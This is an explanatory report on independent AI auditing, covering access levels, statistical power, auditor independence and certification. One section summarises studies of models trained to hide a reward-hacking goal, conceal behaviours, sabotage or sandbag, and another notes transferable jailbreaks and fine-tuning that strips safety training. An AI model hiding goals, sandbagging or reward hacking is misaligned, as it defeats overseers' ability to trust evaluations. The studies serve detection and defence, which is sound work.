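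The possibility of losing access also affects assessors who have been admitted. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this influenced some of their judgements about drafting, editing and redaction, without OpenAI having to threaten anyone. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for being so open.

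A commenter on the LessWrong forum, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticizes OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. If companies do not offer this voluntarily, the commenter suggests considering a law that would require it for incidents above a certain severity.

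The NTSB also shows that investigators can use a company's knowledge without giving it control. The agency invites aircraft makers and airlines to contribute technical experts, but it runs the investigation and decides what goes in the final report.

Developers can reply that forcing them to admit outsiders would be risky while, as the Forum says, few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Results are also hard to compare because assessors have no common technical standards. Cooperation can also produce more than a contract requires. OpenAI had agreed to give METR two days but gave it six, and it shared far more transcripts than it had at first. A company fighting a legal order might have handed over only what the order listed.

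The shortage is a good reason to turn away an assessor who cannot keep a secret or run a sound test, but it does not justify turning away everyone. It should also matter less over time. The Forum itself wants clearer guidelines on what access each kind of assessment needs, and accreditation to identify qualified assessors. With those in place, a developer could still choose the virologist best suited to its question, but it would have to choose someone, and it could not end the work because it disliked the first draft of the report. Until then, developers could at least publish the names of qualified assessors they have refused, with their reasons.

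## How much deeper access reveals, and whether it can be shared safely

How much an auditor can learn from black-box access alone depends largely on what they want to show and how many questions they can ask.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Auditors can use Cen and Alur's hypothesis test to work out in advance how much access they need. After choosing a presumption (the null hypothesis), they decide how often they are willing to wrongly flag a tool that complies with the rule, commonly 5 per cent of the time (the significance level). They then look for the test with the best chance of catching a tool that breaks the rule (its power). With these figures and some assumptions about the applicants, they can calculate how much evidence they need. If queries can supply it, they don't have to see inside the model.

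The auditor's starting presumption affects who has to produce the evidence. If the auditor presumes that a hiring tool complies, the vendor gains by disclosing as little as possible, because the auditor can't rebut the presumption without enough data. The vendor has to supply enough data to prove compliance if the auditor starts by presuming that the tool doesn't comply.

New York City's rules for hiring tools call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur point out that the rules never specify which presumption the audit should test. This is a serious gap because a statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm one. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, the audit will almost never produce a significant result, however many applications the employer hands over.

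Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum partly because it is convenient. An auditor can reuse the same test on another vendor's tool, or on next year's version, without either vendor having to explain how its tool works.

### How many queries an auditor needs

Suppose the hiring tool advances 30 per cent of younger applicants and 24 per cent of older ones. The impact ratio is 0.8, exactly on the US regulators' "four-fifths" threshold. An auditor who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, at 5 per cent significance, needs this many résumés in each group:

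(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the two groups' results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the gap between them. Because the auditor divides by the square of the gap, a gap half as large would take about four times as many résumés. With 100 résumés per group, the auditor would detect the original gap about 16 per cent of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that there was no gap.

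Even 855 résumés per group would show only that the two rates differ, and the vendor could reply that the rule allows any ratio of 0.8 or more. If the true ratio were 0.75, with the tool advancing 22.5 per cent of older applicants, the auditor would need about 8,500 résumés per group to show that the ratio was below 0.8 at the same significance and power. The threshold set by the rule therefore affects how much an audit costs.

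Rare behaviour takes even more queries to detect. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in 10,000 on average, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* queries is 0.9999 to the power of *n*. An auditor therefore needs about 30,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and should expect to see about three in that many queries.

If each query cost one cent, the 1,710 résumés would cost about $17 and the 30,000 questions $300. A small charity could afford either. But reading 30,000 answers at a minute each would take one person about three months of full-time work. Software could sort them instead, although a program that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about 30 false alarms along with the three real cases. If each test were a long task that cost $5 to run, 30,000 tests would cost $150,000, which a government institute could pay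 and most newspapers could not.

Permission may be harder to get than money. A reporter can't easily send 1,710 invented applicants through an employer's website unnoticed. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how fast the public can query a model may prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, suggests that capping an auditor's queries might be appropriate, because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the whole model. A cap of 10,000 would allow the simpler résumé audit, but an auditor looking for an answer that appears on average once in 10,000 queries would miss it 37 per cent of the time.

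The figure of 30,000 also holds only if the auditor asks the kind of question that triggers the behaviour. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, an auditor who never types that phrase could ask a million questions without finding the misbehaviour.

### What the inside of a model adds

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 for deeper access mainly because it lets auditors look for failures instead of waiting to come across them. An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use them to search for an input that makes the model fail.

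Attackers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 without seeing inside either model. They found inputs that broke an open model, whose weights anyone could download, and the same inputs worked on the closed ones. This is good evidence that white-box methods are powerful, and that outsiders can sometimes use them against closed models without the developer's help.

An auditor who can fine-tune a model may find out what it would do for someone who stole its weights. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse a request without removing its ability to carry it out, and researchers have undone that training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples.

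Casper and colleagues also explain that having the developer's code and settings could save auditors weeks or months of trial and error, because the developer has already worked out how to fine-tune the large model. An auditor who can test the model separately from its filters can also tell whether the model itself is safe or only appears safe because of the filters.

Their paper surveys techniques but does not measure how much more an auditor finds by using them. Researchers have since tried to measure this by planting a flaw in a model and seeing which auditors can find it.

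### Experiments with planted flaws

The best-known study is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a language model the goal of exploiting flaws in how its training graded its answers, a form of reward hacking, and trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it.

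People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a July 2025 rerun with AI agents as the auditors. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the goal. But Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

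A larger set of tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), produced a different result. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and each trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs.

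The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI system to write varied pieces of raw text, which the model then continued outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools were also black-box. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with stronger training against confession.

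One of the 14 behaviours shows how both results can be true. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version of the model, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting with it. The agent succeeded in eight runs with a tool that breaks a model's activations into recognisable concepts, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

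These figures depend on the auditor as well as the tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often left its tools unused, including a basic version of the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A skilled human might get more out of a model's internals. The black-box tools also gave the agent more access than most of the public has, since a normal chat window doesn't let people feed a model raw text or write the opening of its reply.

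Models that don't hide anything are easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared two harmless models.

Sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, proved much harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which were sandbagging. In the first round, the team could question the models and examine their activations, but could not train them. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly labelled all three of the other models as sandbagging. In the second round, the team could train the models and classified two correctly, still below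 the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Training was much more useful for measuring what the models could do. A single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so the team could not use the improvement to tell which ones were. For a biological weapons test, though, the model's capability matters most, and an inspector who can fine-tune the model may be able to measure that well without ever learning whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which sandbag for reasons of their own might be harder to restore than the ones the team built.

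Auditing with queries alone has worked best on simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. One kind of flaw made a factor known to raise a patient's risk appear to lower it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could request as many predictions as it could fit into each run, which typically took 16 minutes, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Giving it the weights of two of the models barely changed how accurately it described them.

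It also raised many false alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60 per cent of these failed the test the two had set beforehand. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15 per cent of all 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor who published the whole list would make many false accusations against the developer.

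The stroke models are a good comparison for a hiring tool that turns an application form into a score. Each took only 25 inputs, so an auditor could vary them systematically, whereas a chatbot accepts any text. But GPT-6 Astra received a precise score for every imaginary patient, so an auditor would need the vendor to reveal the hiring tool's scores to repeat this success.

These experiments support some kinds of deeper access more than others. Fine-tuning clearly helps testers measure a hidden ability, and searching the training data helped in the hidden-goal game. Reading activations has had mixed results so far. Much of the improvement came from better black-box access, with precise scores, raw text and plenty of queries. A developer could give an auditor all of that, and let them fine-tune the model, while keeping the weights on its own servers.

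None of these experiments tested access to emails, logs or staff, so the case for looking at records rests on examples such as the bias check that Rotterdam never ran. The planted flaws in them may also be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

### Three access levels

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It recognises three standards, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but does not specify what each means in practice. To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that a developer can give an evaluator, each including everything in the one before. These are distinct from AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

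| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, including to versions without filters or safety training; the model's written reasoning | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities of possible next words | Full activations and gradients; free choice of how to retrain the model |
| Information | System prompt; topics in the training data; how well the safeguards perform | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports |
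| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | The biggest jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

The match with the Code is their own interpretation, and they note that a developer could follow best practice and still fall short of what the Code requires. Even Level 1 requires more access than paying customers get, since they cannot switch off a model's filters. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the model for a week or less, which would have been too short for Level 1.

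Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 today. They point out that companies have already given some outsiders each of the main kinds of model access in Level 2, though not necessarily all at once. Level 3 is more speculative. They reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

The suggested uses also depend on knowing how capable a model is before anyone outside has tested it properly. A developer that mistook a large jump in capability for a minor update would offer Level 1, the level least likely to reveal the mistake.

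### Models that outsiders cannot query

Outsiders can't query a model that the developer keeps for its own staff. Some other models are available only to approved organisations, and in July 2026 the US government was helping to choose them. A university or newspaper that isn't approved has to rely on what the approved users choose to publish.

Brundage and colleagues' proposal to audit internal use would help licensed auditors but not academics, civil society groups or journalists, who can now test public models without anyone's permission. That freedom becomes less useful as developers hold back more of their best models.

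A legal right to black-box access could include unreleased models, but it would be harder to justify for them. Black-box access is usually the safest kind because the auditor sees only what a customer would see. But if a developer has held a model back because its answers could help someone attack a power grid, even an auditor who only asks it questions would need vetting and supervision.

### What could go wrong

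Some leaks would mainly hurt the developer. An evaluator who sees a model's next-word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. With activations and gradients, a skilled evaluator might recover some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work for several developers could carry know-how from one to another without copying any files.

Leaking ways around a safeguard would hurt the public too. A dishonest evaluator could also use a version of the model without safety training to plan a cyberattack. The hiring tool carries less risk because a leak would not help anyone make a weapon.

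Developers already take similar risks with their own staff. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies constantly try to hire each other's researchers. This is a fair response to developers who treat every outsider as a special danger, but each extra person who knows a secret still adds some risk.

Deeper access also takes staff time. Employees have to build the interface, answer evaluators' questions and monitor what they do, and the people who know how to do this may be busy preparing the same model for release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, to avoid negotiating each contract from scratch, and a single member of staff to deal with evaluators. They argue that since companies already volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak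 support for deeper access, because it suggests only that companies find today's limited access worthwhile. They might not think the same about giving evaluators access to gradients.

### Safeguards, and whom they would let in

Under structured access, the auditor sends an instruction, such as "train the model on these 50 examples", and gets back only the results. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 this way. In another version, the auditor receives a mock model and mock data, uses them to write and debug tests, and then submits the tests to run on the real model and data.

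This prevents simple copying, but the developer must still consider what the results reveal. Casper and colleagues explain that a small sample of the weights would probably be harmless, but some calculations that combine weights with activations could let someone reconstruct the weights. The developer can also see the auditor's tests and could adjust the model to pass them.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs calculations even the machine's owner can't see, could protect both the vendor and the auditor. The vendor would load the model, the auditor would load the résumés, and both would see only the scores they had agreed to release. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools must become more efficient before they can work reliably on very large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. A hiring model is much smaller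 than a frontier model, so it would probably be a better place to start.

On-site review gives auditors the most freedom, because they can follow up a surprising result without waiting for someone to add a feature to an interface. The developer can ban outside devices, escort visitors and check their backgrounds. Casper and colleagues compare this with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. A locked room prevents auditors from taking files, but they can still remember what they read. On-site review also favours organisations that can afford to send experts away for a month.

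Confidentiality agreements cover what auditors remember. They deter leaks by threatening a penalty but can't rule them out, and how well they work depends on the developer's ability to identify who leaked. Financial auditors are subject to professional rules and regulators as well as contracts, and similar rules for AI auditors would give developers more reason to trust them.

Lawyers are used to such agreements, and court-ordered disclosure already depends on similar restrictions. Journalists would find them much harder to accept, because they have little reason to investigate what they cannot publish. A newspaper investigating a hiring tool might accept terms like those in the pymetrics contract, which gave the company no veto over findings.

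Of the four safeguards, structured access would do the most to let more groups conduct audits. A good interface is expensive to build, but admitting each later team costs far less than admitting the first, whereas every on-site visit needs a room and an escort. A university in Nairobi could use the interface as easily as a consultancy in San Francisco. The developer could give each team an account that expires automatically, limit it to the functions the team needs and record every command. A civil society group without engineers could propose questions and work with university engineers to answer them.

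These safeguards reduce the need to trust an auditor not to copy the model, but anyone who reads a dangerous answer must still be trusted with it. For the hiring tool, there is no strong security reason to refuse structured access to any of the four groups in the case for wider access, provided the terms protect applicants' data. For a biological weapons test, the interface may be just as secure, but the auditor could still learn something dangerous, and that can't be undone. A university virologist might qualify to see the answers after vetting, while a newspaper probably should not see them.

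Someone also has to settle disputes over particular requests. If a developer refuses to return a set of activations because they might expose the weights, the auditor may suspect it of hiding a problem. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which the developer can object and someone rules on the objection. That person would need to understand the mathematics and have no stake in the outcome. If the developer ruled on its own objections, it could promise broad access but block the few queries that might reveal problems.

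## Whether an auditor chosen and paid by the developer can be independent

Even an auditor with full access may decide not to report everything it finds. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool pays an auditor $50,000 a year, and the auditor measures an impact ratio of 0.78 for older applicants, just under the usual threshold of 0.8. The auditor could report 0.78 and perhaps lose next year's fee, or it could discard a few awkward résumés as errors and report 0.81. The auditor knows the vendor can hire someone else, so the vendor doesn't have to offer a bribe.

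If enough developers look for lenient auditors, a reputation for leniency attracts clients and strict firms lose work. Auditors can have other ties to a developer too. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that assessors may own shares in the company or hope to work there, and that a small firm may rely on a single client. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Even evaluators who charge nothing depend on companies' goodwill for access, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

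### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these incentives distort audits comes from pollution audits of factories. In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited the plant three times, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules already included several protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

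Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities and, for a randomly chosen half, made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
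- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of these plants, without telling the auditors in advance.

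Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent.

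Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest audit.

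Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, the auditor might secretly hand back part of a higher fee, and repeat measurements alone would not remove the auditor's desire to please the next client. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

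Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reforms in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so officials cannot choose them either. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant, compared with costs of $1,300. But their experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually learn to collude.

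### What carries over to AI

Most of this could work for hiring tools. Many firms could run a standard test with paired résumés, and a second team could put the same pairs through the same version of the tool. A regulator could assign auditors at random, charge vendors a fixed fee and repeat a fifth of the tests.

Frontier AI has far fewer auditors than the Gujarat experiment, where 42 firms were working at the plants in the first year. Random assignment could still help with only three AI auditors, because a developer could not drop one for being strict. But it might assign a cybersecurity firm to test for biological weapons risks, and conflicts of interest might rule out the only suitable team. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. They add that auditors in a small market may have more reputation to protect, although American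 experience suggests that reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from a frontier model. Two good laboratories should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two good teams may disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. A second team could still check the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the first team ran the tests it listed and whether those tests give similar results when repeated. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available. A bonus for accuracy would be harder to design, since nobody has a true answer to compare with the auditor's judgement.

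Someone must also be able to act on honest reports. Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so managers knew that a bad reading could cost them money. The regulator could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit. Most outside evaluators of AI have no regulator with such powers behind them. A central pool could pay their fees, but the developer would still control their access.

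### Unpaid academics at Meta

A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election shows how much that control can matter. Facebook (2020) announced that two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, would lead the outside researchers and that they had selected 15 others. The company, now called Meta, paid for the study, but the academics took no money from it. They controlled the research design and had the final say on how to interpret the results. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said they had "full operational and intellectual independence".

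Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership for three years, spending more than 500 hours in meetings and conducting 41 interviews. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission", for reasons he gave in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

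Meta could refuse the academics' requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them try out new designs for Facebook. They also never had the raw data on individual users. Academics who work with social media companies often get such data by becoming temporary employees. This group had refused to do that or take the money, which made them more dependent on Meta's staff. They checked the code and relied on Meta's researchers to work with the data.

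For one paper, the academics wanted network data on who follows whom, but Meta would not provide it for individual users. After a journal had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used a different kind, which another paper in the project was using. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more.

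Meta also influenced which of the 17 planned papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with experiments they expected to show small effects. They had an innocent reason, since these experiments were the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed. But many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. Meta had wanted to publish its own statement about the findings before the papers appeared, and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker objected. The journal *Science* later disputed the company's interpretation.

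Wagner did not find that Meta had changed any results, but Meta could influence what the public learned by controlling the data and suggesting an order of work. METR, which also took no fee, similarly depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

Refusing payment also limits who can take part. Wagner pointed out that the American academics could use their institutions' resources to pay for assistants and publicity, which experts in many other countries could not do. Requiring auditors to work for free would exclude most of the civil society groups that already struggle to afford this work.

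*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a matter of who controls the funding, computing power, data and model access, and whether evaluators can publish, replicate and continue their work. By this standard, auditors who accept free use of a model depend on the developer even if the developer pays them nothing. The paper recommends written access terms that last for several years. These would make it harder for a developer to punish an evaluator for a critical report by cutting off access to the next model, but they would also commit the developer to an evaluator whose work might prove poor.

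### Who selects the auditor and who pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would both choose and pay assessors. Leading AI companies might each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 this would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the cost of auditing a large American company's accounts. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would move assessors to a different company after a set period to keep them from becoming too close to one client.

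If a fund chose and paid the assessor, the assessor could write a harsh report without losing its fee or its next assignment. The fund would need enough expertise to match assessors to questions. Rotating assessors would require each new team to spend time learning how the company works, and rotation is weak protection by itself, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports. Because a company could still obstruct an assessor, Koivula and Tlaie want a protected way to report interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

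One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start a fund that pays assessors. The plan doesn't oblige companies to keep contributing, so the fund's managers might avoid strict assessors for fear of losing money, just as a private auditor avoids strict findings for fear of losing a client. A compulsory levy would fix this, but it would need a law. Governments could instead pay out of general taxation, but an auditor might then worry about offending a minister who sets its budget.

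Auditors can protect their independence to some extent by having other sources of income. Buck Shlegeris writes that Redwood Research would not want to lose its official relationships with AI developers but would survive without them. A firm whose only work is auditing two developers would be at risk of closing if it lost them as clients.

### Fees, shares and future jobs

A ban on payment tied to an audit's outcome stops a developer from offering, say, $100,000 for a pass and $50,000 for a fail. Such a ban costs almost nothing, and the FRONTIER Act would include one for its compliance audits. But an auditor who hopes for another contract would still have a reason to please the developer. The ban should still allow accuracy bonuses like those in Gujarat, which rewarded auditors for matching an independent measurement, whether or not the plant passed.

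Evaluators have also begun to set common terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations. The forum's AEF-1 standard, dated December 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. A shared minimum makes it harder for a developer to reject one evaluator's terms and get weaker ones from another, though the developer can still hire an evaluator that does not follow the standard.

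*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that AEF-1's conditions include a recusal rule for people who hold equity. Someone with $200,000 of shares in a developer could lose a lot of money by reporting a serious problem. But Koivula and Tlaie note that the rule could exclude many former employees of developers, who usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Requiring them only to disclose their shares would let them work on audits, but readers would have to guess whether the money had affected their judgement.

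*Key Institutional Considerations* also argues against auditors selling advice. An auditor who helped design a safeguard would later be assessing its own work, and could become as reluctant to upset a valuable consulting client as Arthur Andersen was. If the two jobs are separated, auditors lose a source of income and developers have to explain their systems to two firms.

A cooling-off period bars auditors from joining a developer for a time after assessing it, for example a year, so they have less reason to impress its managers in the hope of a job. The cost falls mostly on the auditors, who give up a well-paid option, so audit firms may have to offer higher salaries to attract them.

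### The right to publish

None of these rules helps the public if the developer can withhold the report. A company could commission three audits and release only the most favorable, even if every auditor was honest. Giving auditors the right to publish without the developer's approval prevents this. But it may make developers share less, and an auditor could accidentally reveal a trade secret or a way around a safeguard.

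A contract can reduce these risks without giving the developer a veto. It could allow 30 days for review, as the pymetrics contract did, and list the only kinds of information the developer may remove. The auditor would then publish the report, mark each deletion and say whether it affects the conclusions. Given the dispute over Meta's statement, the contract should also bar the developer from describing the findings before readers can see them.

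The auditor also needs control of its working records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much company control over evaluators' notes could undermine an assessment. If the notes must stay on the developer's computers for security, the contract could forbid the developer to read or delete them. The paper also recommends agreeing on access rights in advance, but acknowledges that nobody can foresee everything an evaluator will need.

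### What an audit report should disclose

Readers cannot judge an auditor's independence without knowing the terms of the work. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, proposes a standard set of facts for every audit report to include, in six categories. It also scores 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025, on how fully they disclosed each fact, from 0 (no information) to 2 (thorough).

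| Category | What an auditor of the hiring tool might disclose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Their qualifications and previous audits | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | The version of the tool, the aim of the test and when the findings expire | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | How they built the résumé pairs and interpreted the gaps | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Whether they saw scores or only rejections, and how much time and money they had | 0.35 |
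| Integrity | Who selected them, who paid them and on what terms | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

Only three of the 20 reports, all by developers, mentioned conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation chose its auditors. Even these mostly described the terms for people who took the tests as a human comparison. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero for integrity. The scores cover only what the evaluators disclosed, so a zero does not mean that they were biased, but readers could not tell from the reports whether they were.

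Of the 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, only eight required or recommended disclosure about integrity, and only two about access. Their scoring was coarse and does not cover later reports, such as METR's on OpenAI, which disclosed far more. Some of the ten experts they interviewed said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation. That makes it hard for a careful new firm to compete with a famous one.

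None of the 20 reports specified what would make its findings out of date. For the hiring tool, this could be one sentence stating that the result no longer applies if the vendor retrains the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), adds that evaluators should state which kind of use they are testing. A chatbot that is safe with ordinary customers may not be safe with someone who spends a week trying to misuse it.

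An auditor also has to decide what to report when a developer refuses access. If the auditor reports its best guess, a company with bad results gains by hiding them. But assuming the worst can damage the auditor's credibility. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, which rated AI companies on safety and initially gave Google a poor security score because it had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. An auditor could avoid both problems by listing the developer's claim as unverified, naming the evidence it requested and giving the developer's reason for refusing.

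## What certification and registration schemes screen for, and whom they exclude

Developers can turn an auditor away because they doubt its skill or its ability to keep secrets. A government or professional body can address those doubts by deciding in advance who is fit to audit. It needs a test of fitness, such as an exam, a security inspection or a form with a fee, and the test it chooses largely determines who passes.

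Suppose four teams want to check the hiring tool for age bias: an accountancy firm, two university professors, a charity for older workers and a newspaper. Official schemes often test how auditors store personal data, which would suit the firm and perhaps the professors. They hardly ever test how well auditors understand a 60-year-old's search for work, a test that would suit the charity.

Test results are also sometimes wrong. Suppose 100 teams apply, 60 of them competent, and the test passes 90 per cent of the competent teams and 20 per cent of the others. Then 54 competent teams and 8 incompetent ones pass, so a client who picks a certified team at random gets a competent one 87 per cent of the time instead of 60. But the test also turns away six competent teams. That loss is worth accepting if the six would have done the same work as the other 54, but not if they are the only ones who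 would have thought to ask about age.

### Why screen auditors at all

An incompetent audit can do more harm than no audit. If an unqualified consultant approves a hiring tool, the employer has a reason to keep using it and rejected applicants have less reason to complain.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, is a study of who audits AI systems. The three listed 438 people at 189 organisations who did audits or closely related work, interviewed industry leaders and got 152 answers to an anonymous survey. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, 11 of them as a third party, so the answers come largely from people who study audits or campaign about them. The field had few widely used standards, and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told the interviewers that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

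The last of the survey's six recommendations is to evaluate auditors formally and "potentially" to accredit them. The qualifier makes sense, because an accrediting body needs an agreed standard to test applicants against. The survey also recommends clear audit standards and compulsory disclosure of key findings, and both would help even without accreditation.

Two cases in *Who Audits the Auditors?* suggest the limits of screening auditors for skill. Pymetrics promoted a study of its hiring models as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting an audit it had commissioned from ORCAA and of making readers accept a confidentiality agreement before they could see the report. The auditors in both cases were skilled, so an exam would not have prevented either problem. A rule on what companies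 may call an independent audit might have helped in the pymetrics case, and a duty to publish might have helped in HireVue's.

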